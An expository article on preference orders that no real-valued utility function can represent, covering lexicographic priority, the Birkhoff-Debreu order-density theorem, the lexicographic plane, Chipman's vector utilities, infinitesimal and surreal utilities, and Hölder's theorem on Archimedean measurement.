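# Representing preferences that have no real-valued utility function

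## Preferences, utility functions and the three conditions behind real-valued utility

In decision theory and economics, a utility function represents someone's preferences by assigning each option a value, so that one option is at least as good as another for that person exactly when its value is at least as high. The values are nearly always real numbers, the numbers on the ordinary continuous line, which are easy to add, average and maximise. Most of the theory of rational choice takes them for granted. But some orderly preferences cannot be represented by real numbers, usually because one consideration outranks another without limit. For example, a person might refuse any increase in the risk of death, however slight, for any gain in comfort. Theorists have found other ways to represent such preferences, including lists of numbers compared entry by entry and number systems that contain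 infinitely small quantities.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) connects the habit of using real numbers for utility with the economic idea of substitutability, which says that one can always induce a person to give up some of one good by offering some amount of another. The idea goes back at least to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Giving one good unlimited priority over another violates this assumption, and how much that matters depends on what the numbers are used for. They may be used only to preserve the ranking, or also to add up, so that two goods together are worth the sum of their separate values. They may also be used to value a gamble as the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A different condition guarantees real values for each of these uses, and a preference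 can satisfy one condition while violating another.

### Preference orders and utility functions

A preference order is a complete and transitive ranking of options. Completeness means that for any two options x and y, x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both, in which case the agent is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

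Completeness and transitivity are both open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity has a firmer defence in the money pump argument. An agent who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A, ending up with what they started with but less money. Even complete and transitive preferences may have no real-valued utility function if they give one good unlimited priority over another.

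If u is a utility function, then u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its values is meaningful. Any strictly increasing transformation of an ordinal utility, such as doubling or cubing every value, therefore represents the same preferences. A representation theorem is a proof that any preferences satisfying stated axioms can be mapped into a given ordered system, such as the real numbers, without loss of structure.

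### Death, a fair result and a good result

A patient is choosing among treatments with three possible outcomes: death (D), a fair result (B) and a good result (A). The patient prefers A to B and B to D. No treatment is certain to work as hoped, so the patient is choosing among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Each lottery gives A, B and D the probabilities a, b and d, which sum to 1. The patient first minimises d and then, among lotteries with the same d, maximises a.

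The patient therefore chooses a treatment that is sure to bring the fair result over one that brings the good result with probability 0.999999 and death with probability 0.000001. If two treatments both carry a 2 per cent risk of death, and the chances of a good result are 50 and 60 per cent, the patient picks the one with the 60 per cent chance.

This is a lexicographic order, which compares vectors by their first component and uses each later component only to break ties. Dictionaries order words by their letters in the same way. The vector for the patient's lottery is (1 − d, a), where 1 − d is the chance of survival and a is the chance of a good result.

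Preferences like this patient's appear in several literatures. Blume and colleagues describe a model by John Chipman in which an investor minimises the probability of ruin and, among gambles with equal probability of ruin, maximises expected wealth. If there are only two wealth levels above ruin, the investor's preference order has the same structure as the patient's. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study decision problems with a critically unsafe outcome. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any lottery with a positive chance of that outcome is worse than every lottery without it, and the patient treats death this way.

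### Preserving the ranking

The three outcomes on their own have a real-valued utility function. For example, u(D) = 0, u(B) = 1 and u(A) = 2 preserve the ranking, as would 0, 1 and 1,000. Any preference order over finitely many options has an ordinal real utility, since one can sort the options and number them from the bottom.

The result extends to any countable set of options, meaning one whose members can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. Numbering from the bottom may now be impossible, because there may be no worst option, or there may be infinitely many options between any two. Peter Fishburn's *Ordinal measurement* gives a proof that avoids this problem. The standard construction groups tied options into levels and lists the levels in any order. The first level gets the weight 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. The value of an option is the sum of the weights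 of all levels strictly below its own. If x is better than y, every level below y is also below x, by transitivity, and so is y's own level. The value of x therefore exceeds the value of y by at least the weight of y's level. For the three outcomes, listed as A, B, D, this gives u(D) = 0, u(B) = 1/8 and u(A) = 3/8.

Uncountable sets also need a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable collection of options such that, whenever x is strictly better than y, the collection contains some z where x is at least as good as z and z is at least as good as y. The fractions are such a collection for the real line, since a fraction lies between any two different real numbers. In *Axiomatic Measurement Theory*, Luce and Narens (1981) give the general result that an order can be represented by real numbers if and only if it has a finite or countable order-dense subset.

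Luce and Narens also regard purely ordinal scales as far too weak for measurement, because arbitrary increasing transformations do not preserve notions such as rate of change. Such transformations can also reverse comparisons of averages, so anyone who wants to add or average utilities needs more than an ordinal scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one pair of prospects has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. An even chance over the first pair averages 3, and an even chance over the second averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of the four prospects the same, but the second average becomes 5, which is now higher than the first.

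### Adding up over goods and over differences

Length is the standard example of an additive quantity. The total length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. The corresponding requirement for preferences is that u(x and y together) = u(x) + u(y).

The Archimedean axiom, the condition that matters here, requires that enough copies of any positive quantity, however small, exceed any other quantity. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, explain it with rods. Copies of a short rod, laid end to end, eventually extend past any other rod, so no rod is infinitely longer than another. Given this axiom and further conditions on how the objects combine, Hölder's theorem of 1901 shows that they have an additive real-valued measure, which is unique once a unit is chosen.

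Without the axiom, an additive real utility may not exist. Suppose a hospital applies the patient's priorities to whole programmes of care. A programme (m, n) prevents m deaths and raises n other patients from the fair result to the good one. The hospital ranks programmes by m and uses n to break ties, and running two programmes together adds their entries. An additive utility would assign (0, 1) a positive number e and (1, 0) a finite number K. Then n copies of (0, 1), which together make (0, n), would have utility ne, and this exceeds K when n is greater than K/e. But the hospital ranks (0, n) below (1, 0) for every n, so no additive real utility can represent its ranking.

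An ordinal utility function does exist, namely u(m, n) = m + n/(n + 1), where m is the number of deaths prevented and n is the number of improved patients. The fraction grows with n but never reaches 1, so no number of improved patients makes up for a single prevented death. The values do not add, since one improved patient counts for 1/2 and two count for 2/3.

Comparisons of differences involve the same addition. Someone may judge that the step from D to B is a greater improvement than the step from B to A, and may want u(B) − u(D) to be larger than u(A) − u(B) to reflect this. Narens and Luce regard the measurement of differences as readily reducible to the measurement of lengths, because neighbouring intervals join end to end as rods do. The Archimedean axiom then requires that enough equal steps cover any interval. If the step from D to B outweighs any number of steps the size of the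 one from B to A, no real-valued utility can represent both sizes. Assigning 0, 1 and 2 to D, B and A makes the two steps equal, which is harmless in an ordinal utility but wrong in one whose differences are meant to represent the sizes of the steps.

### Linearity in probabilities

A linear utility is a utility function whose value for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. For the patient's lotteries this means

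u(a, b, d) = a·u(A) + b·u(B) + d·u(D).

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found the axioms behind this formula in the 1940s. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity requires that an outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some lottery over those two. Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if they have a linear real utility, which is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

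Continuity is the axiom that lets us assign numbers to preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, and if we use 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must have utility 4. The proof that Fishburn outlines in *Expected utility* also fixes two reference points, then values anything between them using the lottery between them that is equally preferred.

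The patient is never indifferent between a sure B and a lottery that gives A with probability 1 − ε and D with probability ε. If ε is positive, however small, the patient prefers B. If ε is zero, the lottery is just A, which the patient prefers to B. Shakerinava and colleagues use the same argument to show that an infinitely bad outcome violates continuity.

Trying to assign the numbers anyway leads to the same place. Whatever finite values one picks, a linear utility ranks the lottery above a sure B whenever

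ε < (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(D)).

The right-hand side is always positive. With u(A) = 2, u(B) = 1 and u(D) = −1,000,000, it is 1/1,000,002, so an agent with these utilities accepts any risk of death below about one in a million to get A instead of B. Lowering u(D) lowers this threshold but never to zero, so the agent would still accept some small chance of D, whereas the patient accepts none.

The patient's ranking violates only continuity and satisfies the other three axioms. It is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion shrinks the differences between them in d and in a by the same factor. This neither reverses a difference nor reduces it to zero, so the patient ranks the two mixtures the same way as the original lotteries.

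Whether that counts against the patient is disputed. Blume and colleagues report the complaint that continuity, unlike the other axioms, is assumed more for mathematical convenience than because it is true of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends continuity by pointing out that many people who deny they would accept any probability of death for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The example is good evidence that ordinary people are not like the patient. It also shows that the patient's position is awkward, since nearly every action changes the risk of death a little and the second component would then hardly ever decide anything. But it does not show that the patient's preferences are inconsistent.

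Blume and colleagues, like many economists, call the continuity axiom the "Archimedean axiom", so it can be confused with the Archimedean condition on quantities. Both rule out infinite superiority, but the Archimedean condition concerns copies of a quantity and the continuity axiom concerns mixtures of lotteries. The line between adding and averaging is not perfectly sharp, though. Fishburn, in *Additive measurement*, covers expected utility with the same general theory as the measurement of lengths and differences.

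### Fractional probabilities and real ones

Suppose now that the patient meets only lotteries whose probabilities are fractions. The set of these lotteries is infinite but countable, because one can list all the triples of fractions that sum to 1. The construction with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 therefore gives every such lottery a real number, and the order of the numbers matches the patient's ranking, including the absolute priority of avoiding death. These numbers are not linear in the probabilities. No other real-valued utility for this ranking could be linear either, because ε can be an arbitrarily small fraction and the threshold argument therefore still applies.

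The lottery between A and D shows the failure. As ε shrinks through 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, the lottery approaches a sure A, and a linear utility would approach u(A). The constructed utility rises only towards u(B), because the levels below the lottery gradually come to include every lottery with some chance of death but never a sure B. It jumps to u(A) only when ε reaches zero.

Once lotteries can use every real probability between 0 and 1, the patient's preferences have no ordinal utility function either, even though the patient's priorities haven't changed. Each of the uncountably many levels of risk would need its own interval of the real line, which has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

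The claim that a preference has no real-valued utility function can therefore mean three different things. It can mean that no real numbers preserve the ranking, as with the patient's full set of lotteries, that none preserve it and also add up, as with the hospital's programmes, or that none preserve it and are also linear in probabilities, as with the fractional lotteries. Authors often don't say which they mean. Blume and colleagues write that a numerical representation is "no longer possible" without their Archimedean axiom, but the representation they have just described is a linear one. Shakerinava and colleagues write that a lexicographic order "cannot be scalarized" and illustrate this with a lexicographically ordered square that no order-preserving map can carry onto a line, which is a failure of ordinal utility.

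## Preference orders that no real-valued function can represent

No real-valued ordinal utility represents the patient's preferences over the full set of lotteries, even though two real numbers describe each lottery, the chance of survival and the chance of a good result. The obstacle is the order of the ranking alone, not any requirement that utilities be added or averaged. Tied options must share a value, so one can treat each set of tied options as a single level and look for real numbers that keep the levels in order. Mathematicians call a ranking without ties a chain.

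### Countable orders

If there are only countably many levels, fractions alone can represent the ranking. The nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor proved this by placing the levels one at a time. The levels can be listed in any order, and the first gets the value 0. Each later level gets any fraction above the values of the worse levels already placed and below the values of the better ones. Such a fraction always exists because only finitely many levels already have values, the average of two fractions lies between them, and there is no largest or smallest fraction. Values never change once assigned, and any two levels both have values after finitely many steps, so the numbers preserve the whole ranking. For the patient's three outcomes, listed as A, D, B, the values could be 0 for A, −1 for D and −1/2 for B.

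The earlier construction with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 also gives every countable order a utility. Cantor's proof also shows that a single countable set, the fractions, contains a copy of every countable order. The proof uses only the fact that, given finitely many fractions and finitely many larger ones, there is always another fraction in between.

### Order-dense subsets

A preference order on an uncountable set may or may not have a real-valued utility function. Luce and Narens report that one exists if and only if the set has a countable order-dense subset, a result set out by Garrett Birkhoff in 1948 and Gérard Debreu in 1954. A subset D is order-dense if, whenever x is strictly better than y, some member of D lies between them or is tied with one of them.

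Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, notes that Debreu credited this version of the definition, which allows ties, to Savage. A strict version would exclude some orders that have utility functions. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives the example of the natural numbers. No natural number lies strictly between 3 and 4, so no set of natural numbers is order-dense in the strict sense, even though each number can serve as its own utility.

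To see why the condition is sufficient, list the members of D as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Score each option x against each dᵢ, with 2 points if x is better, 1 if the two are tied and 0 if x is worse. Then let

u(x) = score against d₁ × 1/2 + score against d₂ × 1/4 + score against d₃ × 1/8 + …

A better option never scores lower against any dᵢ. If x is strictly better than y, some dᵢ is no better than x and no worse than y, and it cannot be tied with both. So x scores higher than y against that dᵢ, and u(x) > u(y).

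The condition is also necessary. Suppose u is a real-valued utility function. For every pair of fractions p < q, pick one option whose value lies between p and q, if there is one. This collection is countable because there are countably many pairs of fractions. Call a pair of levels a jump if no other level lies between them, and add an option from the upper level of every jump. There are only countably many jumps, because the values at the two ends of each jump enclose an interval, these intervals do not overlap, and each contains a fraction. The resulting collection is order-dense. If x is better than y and the two form a jump, the collection has a member tied with x. Otherwise some z lies strictly between them, and there are fractions p and q with u(y) < p < u(z) < q < u(x). The option picked for p and q then lies between x and y.

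Giarlotta (2004), in *Representable Lexicographic Products*, uses an equivalent condition that is often easier to check. A chain has a real-valued utility function if and only if it is separable and has at most countably many jumps. A chain is separable if some countable set of options has a member in every non-empty open interval of the chain.

### The lexicographic plane

The lexicographic plane is the standard example of an order that fails the condition. Its options are all pairs (x, y) of real numbers, and the agent compares them by x, using y only to break ties. Debreu showed in 1954 that this order has no real-valued utility function.

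Suppose a real-valued function u represented the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. For every real number x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 0) is less than u(x, 1), and there is an interval between the two values. If x is less than x′, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so u(x, 1) is less than u(x′, 0). The interval for x therefore lies entirely below the interval for x′, and no two intervals overlap. Fix a list of all the rational numbers, and for each x choose the first one on the list that falls inside the interval for x. Because the intervals don't overlap, different values of x give different rational numbers. But there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

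The same argument applies to the patient. For any positive chance of survival x, the lottery in which every survivor gets the good result corresponds to (x, 1), and the lottery in which every survivor gets the fair result corresponds to (x, 0).

The proof uses only two values of y, so an order in which x is any real number and y is either 0 or 1 also has no real-valued utility. This order is separable, but it fails Giarlotta's condition because (x, 0) and (x, 1) form a jump for each of the uncountably many x. If y can be 0, 1 or 2, the order is not even separable. Only (x, 1) lies between (x, 0) and (x, 2), so any set that contains a point from each of these intervals must be uncountable.

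Whether a real-valued utility exists depends on how finely the agent grades the consideration that comes first. Suppose the hospital ranks programmes by the number of deaths prevented and then by the hours of pain relieved, which can be any non-negative real number. Its earlier utility function m + n/(n + 1) still works, with n now standing for hours instead of improved patients. If the hospital puts pain relief first and uses deaths prevented only to break ties, no real-valued utility exists. Both rankings give one consideration unlimited priority over the other, but the leading consideration has uncountably many grades only in the second. More generally, if each consideration in a finite list has a real utility of its own and at least two grades, the ranking has a real-valued utility exactly when every consideration except possibly the last has countably many grades. Even an infinite sequence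 of considerations, each with unlimited priority over all later ones, has a real-valued utility if each has countably many grades.

This makes the failure less of a practical obstacle than it looks. Anyone who records survival chances to a fixed number of decimal places has only countably many grades, so an ordinal utility function can represent their preferences, although it may not be additive or linear in probabilities.

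Cantor found one-to-one maps from many-dimensional sets into a line, and Mandler shows that some of them are utility functions for sensible-looking preferences. Yet textbooks, according to Mandler, often attribute the failure instead to the difficulty of finding such maps. Suppose an agent ranks bundles of bread and milk using a list of thresholds, each consisting of one good and a fractional amount of it. The agent finds the first threshold that only one of two bundles reaches, and prefers that bundle. Any two different bundles contain different amounts of some good, and a fraction lies between those amounts, so the agent is never indifferent between them. The agent also always prefers more of either good. A utility function for these preferences adds 1/3 if the bundle reaches the first threshold, 1/9 if it reaches the second, 1/27 if it reaches the third, and so on. The first threshold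 on which two bundles differ therefore counts for more than all the later ones together. The function is discontinuous, but it gives every point of the plane its own real number.

A continuous preference does not always have a real-valued utility function. A preference is continuous if, whenever x is better than y, everything close enough to x is better than everything close enough to y. This condition concerns distances between options and is separate from the continuity axiom for lotteries. Arias de Reyna, Estévez Toranzo and Hervés Beloso (1993), in *On non representable preferences*, prove that every non-separable metric space has a continuous preference with no utility function. A metric space is a set with distances, and it is non-separable if no countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point. An example is the set of all bounded income streams over infinitely many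 years, where the distance between two streams is the largest gap between them in any year.

### The 2002 classification

Orders without real-valued utilities can also arise from sources other than unlimited priority. The main theorem of *The non-existence of a utility function and the structure of non-representable preference relations* (Beardon, Candeal, Herden and colleagues, 2002) is that a chain has no real-valued utility exactly when it belongs to at least one of four types, which the paper calls long, planar, Aronszajn-like and Souslin.

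A planar chain contains part of the lexicographic plane, and no real-valued utility function can represent that part. Someone who ranks lives by exact length, and breaks ties by whether the person had a garden, has preferences of this kind.

A chain is long if it contains a copy of the first uncountable ordinal, written ω₁, or of ω₁ in reverse. This ordinal can be pictured as an order of chivalry with ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, then a rank above all of those, then another above that, continuing until there are uncountably many ranks but each has only countably many below it. A knight who always prefers a higher rank has no real-valued utility, because each step from one rank to the next would need its own interval of the real line, which has room for only countably many separate intervals. The knight cares only about rank, so no consideration takes priority over another. Cantor's proof gives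 the knight a utility for all the ranks up to any chosen one, since they are countable, so the failure appears only when all the ranks are taken together.

Giarlotta (2005), in *The representability number of a chain*, defines an Aronszajn line as an uncountable chain that is not long and has no uncountable part with a real-valued utility. The lexicographic plane is not an Aronszajn line, since any vertical line in it is uncountable and has a real-valued utility. An Aronszajn line can be built from words whose letters are natural numbers. No word uses a letter twice, and words can have any countable length, including lengths that go on past an infinite sequence of letters. No word can be uncountably long, because there are only countably many letters. We can choose a set of these words so that there are only countably many of each length, every beginning of a chosen word is also chosen, and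 every chosen word can be extended to chosen words of every greater countable length. In alphabetical order, the chosen words form an Aronszajn line.

A Souslin line, like the real line, has no uncountable collection of non-overlapping open intervals. But no countable set of its points meets every open interval, so it is not separable and has no real-valued utility function. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that a Souslin line exists.

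Giarlotta restates the theorem with three cases, omitting Souslin chains because every Souslin line contains an Aronszajn line. The three cases still overlap, since placing a copy of ω₁ above the lexicographic plane produces a chain that is both long and planar. The theorem is therefore best read as a list of obstructions, at least one of which occurs in every complete ranking with no real-valued utility.

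### Chipman's sequences

The economist John Chipman proposed giving up real-valued utility altogether. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, represents utility by a vector of real numbers, and the agent compares two vectors at the first position where they differ. Every preference order can be represented this way if the vectors are long enough. They may have to be transfinite, with components in positions that come after infinitely many others.

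Components of 0 and 1 are enough to prove the result. Arrange the options in a list, possibly transfinite, in which every non-empty set of options has an earliest member. For each option z on the list, write 1 in the vector for x if x is at least as good as z, and 0 if it is not. With the patient's outcomes listed as A, B, D, this gives

- A = (1, 1, 1)
- B = (0, 1, 1)
- D = (0, 0, 1).

If x is better than y, transitivity ensures that the vector for x has a 1 wherever the vector for y does. The vector for x also has a 1 at the position for x, where the vector for y has a 0. So the vectors differ, and the vector for x has the 1 at the first position where they differ. The existence of a suitable list for every set of options depends on the axiom of choice, the principle that one can select a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for selecting.

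*Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024) describes Chipman's case for using such sequences even when a real-valued utility exists. Requiring a real-valued utility amounts to requiring a countable order-dense subset, and Chipman saw no economic reason to expect one. The mathematical point is right, since preferring one thing to another does not involve countability. It is less clear that a sequence with uncountably many positions describes how people choose any better than a real number does.

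Many orders need only a short sequence of real components. Giarlotta's representability number is the smallest number of components that an order needs, which may be transfinite. It is 1 for any order with more than one level and a real-valued utility, 2 for the lexicographic plane and n for lexicographically ordered lists of n real numbers. A four-entry list made up of a real number, a 0 or 1, another real number and another 0 or 1 needs only three real components, because the first 0 or 1 and the real number after it can share one. The order ω₁, Aronszajn lines and Souslin lines all need ω₁ components, so no countable list of real-valued considerations can represent them.

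### Infinitesimals and surreal numbers

A vector can sometimes give way to a single number from a larger number system. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, represents the lexicographic plane by

u(x, y) = x + εy,

where ε is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. The pairs (2, 5) and (2, 7) have utilities 2 + 5ε and 2 + 7ε, so the second is better. The pair (2, 1,000,000) has utility 2 + 1,000,000ε, and (2.001, 0) has utility 2.001. The second is better again, because 1,000,000ε is still smaller than 0.001. In general, any difference in x is a positive real number and outweighs any real multiple of ε, while two pairs with the same x compare by y.

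The values belong to the hyperreal numbers, which contain the reals and obey the same first-order laws of arithmetic. To construct them, Rizza starts with all the first-order sentences that are true of the reals and adds, for every real number r, the requirement that a new number c is greater than r. Any finite number of these requirements can hold in the reals if c is large enough. By the compactness theorem, some number system therefore satisfies all the sentences and requirements together, and 1/c is an infinitesimal in that system.

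Lists of three real numbers need an ε² term, giving the utility x + εy + ε²z, and longer lists add higher powers of ε. The quantity that ε multiplies must not be infinitely large, because if y could equal 1/ε, then εy would be 1 and could outweigh a difference in x. Rizza also covers orders that consist of a copy of the real line with a further order at each point, if each further order has a real-valued utility and some countable sequence of options extends past every option in both directions. The order ω₁ fails the last condition because no countable sequence of ranks reaches past all the others. Rizza cites Skala's earlier theorem that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility in some specially constructed hyperreal system. Rizza's result covers fewer orders, but it works in any hyperreal system with an infinitesimal and gives a simple formula.

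The compactness theorem, as Rizza uses it, depends on the axiom of choice, but most of his representations do not need it. They can use infinite sequences of real numbers instead of hyperreals. Two sequences count as equal if they agree from some position onwards, and one is larger than another if it is at least as large from some position onwards and the two are not equal. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … then behaves as an infinitesimal, and the pair (x, y) becomes the sequence whose nth entry is x + y/n. For (2, 1,000,000) the nth entry is 2 + 1,000,000/n, which is below 2.001 once n exceeds one billion, so (2.001, 0) again ranks higher. This system, which Rizza takes from James Henle, is not a field, and some pairs of sequences in it are not comparable. Rizza's utility functions still work in it, but the proofs that they are continuous do not, because those proofs require every two values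 to be comparable.

Utilities for the lexicographic plane can keep division and complete comparability without the axiom of choice. Quotients of polynomials in ε with real coefficients form an ordered field, which contains the utility x + εy of each point (x, y). This field lacks some first-order properties of the reals. For example, ε is positive but has no square root.

The surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s, contain an order-preserving copy of every chain. Each surreal number corresponds to a sequence of plus and minus signs whose length may be transfinite. The empty sequence is 0, a single plus is 1, and a plus followed by a minus is 1/2. A plus followed by infinitely many minuses is an infinitesimal. At the first position where two sequences differ, a minus is smaller than no sign, which is smaller than a plus. This order resembles Chipman's order on sequences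 of 0 and 1, but surreal numbers can also be added, multiplied and divided.

If every member of one set of surreal numbers is less than every member of another, some surreal number lies between the two sets. This lets Cantor's procedure continue past finitely many steps. One arranges the options in a transfinite list and gives each in turn a value above those of the worse options and below those of the better ones, however many already have values. However, there are too many surreal numbers to form a set, and listing an arbitrary set of options again requires the axiom of choice.

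### Does a richer range explain anything?

One objection to letting theorists choose any ordered range of values is that every preference then has a utility function, so having one explains nothing. Any preference order trivially represents itself, because we can take the levels of the ranking as the values and assign each option to its own level. Mandler similarly remarks that any preference is the lexicographic ordering of a list whose only criterion is the preference itself.

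The objection is correct about pure existence theorems. Every chain embeds in the surreal numbers, so we learn nothing about a particular preference from the fact that it does. The Birkhoff-Debreu theorem is informative because some orders fail its condition. A range richer than the real numbers can be informative in the same way if we fix it in advance and some orders do not embed in it. Utilities of the form x + εy, with x and y real, represent exactly those orders that embed in the lexicographic plane, so they cannot represent ω₁, Aronszajn lines or lexicographically ordered triples of real numbers.

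Mandler measures how much a representation achieves by finding the shortest list of yes-or-no criteria that reproduces the preference. The criteria are applied in order until one separates two options. A ranking with 1,000 levels involves 499,500 comparisons between levels, but ten criteria are enough to reproduce it, since ten binary digits can number all the levels. A preference with a real-valued utility needs at most one infinite run of criteria, such as whether the utility is at least r for each fraction r. The lexicographic plane needs one infinite run for x followed by another for y. Together these runs contain only countably many criteria, while the preference has uncountably many levels, so the representation is still much more compact than the preference itself.

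These runs also explain why real numbers fail. Mandler proves that any preference produced by a single run of such criteria, each at a finite position, has a real-valued utility. In the lexicographic plane, the criteria for y apply only after infinitely many criteria for x have failed to separate the options, and no rearrangement into a single run can reproduce the ranking. For ω₁, by contrast, the shortest list has as many criteria as there are levels, so the objection stands because the representation is no more concise than the order itself. This can also happen when a real-valued utility exists, since a preference with a countably infinite number of levels has one but still needs as many criteria as levels.

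A common range also lets us compare preferences and ask whether small changes in an option produce small changes in its value. *Debreu-like properties of utility representations* (2008) notes that using the real numbers secures continuous representations but excludes many preferences that matter to utility theory. *The Debreu Gap Lemma and some generalizations* (2004) develops a theory of continuity for other ranges. This theory does not automatically apply to Chipman's sequences, and *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* has to treat some of them as tied to obtain a continuous map.

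Being able to calculate with the values is a weaker reply to the objection when only the ranking matters. The formulas x + εy, x³ + εy and x + ε²y all represent the lexicographic order on the plane equally well, but they give different sums and differences. Hyperreal or surreal arithmetic becomes meaningful only when the preferences themselves restrict how values combine, as they do when options add together or when an agent chooses among lotteries.

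## Hölder's theorem and the Archimedean axiom in measurement theory

When options can be combined, as rods can be laid end to end, a utility function may have to preserve the ranking and also give each combination the sum of its parts' utilities. In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder worked out when a real-valued function can do both. Balzer (1992), in *The structuralist view of measurement*, credits Hölder with the first mathematically sound representation theorem, and measurement theory still relies on it.

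### The theorem

An ordered group is a ranked set of quantities that one can add and subtract, where adding the same quantity to two others never changes their order. The hospital's programmes form an ordered group if we allow negative entries. For example, (0, −1) stands for a change that leaves one patient with the fair result instead of the good one. An ordered group is Archimedean if enough copies of any positive element exceed any other element.

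By Hölder's theorem, every Archimedean ordered group is isomorphic to a subgroup of the real numbers under addition. This means one can assign each element a real number so that larger elements get larger numbers and the number for a sum is the sum of the numbers. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Archimedean group* also states the converse, which holds because the real numbers are Archimedean and so are their subgroups. *Ordered groups and topology* (2015) therefore describes the real numbers as universal for Archimedean ordered groups.

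The numbers are unique once we choose a unit. *Lebesgue measure theory and integration theory on non-archimedean real closed fields* (2014) states that exactly one such assignment gives a chosen positive element the value 1. Choosing another unit multiplies every value by the same constant, as when we convert centimetres to inches. Social scientists call this a ratio scale, because the ratio of two values does not depend on the unit.

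Preferences that depend on two considerations can still satisfy the Archimedean axiom. If the hospital counted one prevented death as worth 50 improved patients, 50m + n would be an additive real utility for its programmes, where m is the number of deaths prevented and n is the number of patients improved.

According to Michell (1997), Hölder's seven axioms define a continuous quantity, but the modern theorem also covers quantities with gaps, such as whole numbers of deaths prevented. The modern theorem doesn't need to assume that g + h always equals h + g, because this follows from its other assumptions. Sources disagree about whether Hölder assumed it or proved it. Deroin, Navas and Rivas (2014) write in *Groups, Orders, and Dynamics* that he assumed it, while Chehata (2009), in *On a Theorem on Ordered Groups*, credits him with the first proof that it holds in every Archimedean ordered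 group.

### The proof by counting units

The proof gives a procedure for measuring quantities. We choose a positive quantity as the unit and give it the value 1. To measure another quantity g, we put together n copies of g and count how many whole units fit into them. If q units fit and q + 1 do not, any additive value for g must lie between q/n and (q + 1)/n. We then repeat with a larger n. For a rod g, the counts might be as follows.

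- Seven copies lie between 9 and 10 units, so the value of g lies between 9/7 and 10/7, or about 1.286 and 1.429.
- Seventy copies lie between 94 and 95 units, which narrows the range to between 1.343 and 1.357.
- Seven hundred copies lie between 942 and 943 units, which narrows it to between 1.3457 and 1.3471.

Any two of these ranges overlap. Suppose n copies of g contain at least q units, and m copies contain fewer than r + 1 units. Then mn copies of g contain at least mq units and fewer than n(r + 1) units. So mq is less than n(r + 1), and q/n is less than (r + 1)/m. Every lower bound is therefore below every upper bound. The width of the range is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so exactly one real number satisfies all the bounds, and that number is the value of g.

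The value of g and h together equals the sum of their separate values because the rounding error in the count does not grow with the number of copies. Suppose seven copies of another rod h lie between 4 and 5 units. Seven copies of g and h together then lie between 13 and 15 units, so the joint count is 13 or 14, while the separate counts add up to 13. OrderedSemigroups, an online project that works through the proof, shows that the joint count for n copies never exceeds the sum of the separate counts by more than one. This difference divided by n approaches zero as n grows.

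The values also preserve the ranking. If g is less than h, then n copies of g contain no more units than n copies of h, so g cannot get a higher value. The two values also cannot be equal, because the difference h − g is positive. Some number k of copies of that difference therefore exceeds the unit, so the values of g and h differ by at least 1/k.

The proof needs the Archimedean axiom in two places, and it fails for the hospital's ranking at both. The first is where we count how many units fit into a programme. If the unit is one improved patient, (0, 1), we cannot measure the programme (1, 0), because every whole number of units fits into it and there is no largest count.

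The second is the last step, which gives different quantities different values. If the unit is one prevented death, (1, 0), the counts all exist, but any number of copies of (0, 1) contains zero whole units. The programme (0, 1) therefore gets the value 0, and in general (m, n) gets the value m. These values are additive and never reverse the ranking, but they give (1, 0) and (1, 5) the same value even though the hospital prefers (1, 5).

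### Extensive structures

The objects people measure rarely form a group because they lack negative elements. For example, no rod has negative length. Suppes (1969), in *A Set of Independent Axioms for Extensive Quantities*, mentions that one can get around this by embedding the objects in an Archimedean ordered group and then applying Hölder's theorem. The negative elements come from differences between positive ones, much as the negative integers come from differences between counting numbers.

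The standard modern treatment is *Foundations of Measurement* by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, whose first volume appeared in 1971. They work with extensive structures, in which some pairs of objects combine into larger objects. *Measurement without Archimedean Axioms* (Narens 1974) gives axioms for these structures that amount to the following when the objects are rods.

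- The ranking of rods by length is complete and transitive.
- When three rods combine, it makes no difference which two are joined first.
- If a and c can combine and b is no longer than a, then c and b can combine, and the result is no longer than a and c together.
- If a is longer than b, there is a rod d such that b and d together are no longer than a.
- Two rods together are longer than either alone.
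- No rod is longer than every combination of two rods.
- If copies of a rod keep combining without end, no rod is longer than all the results.

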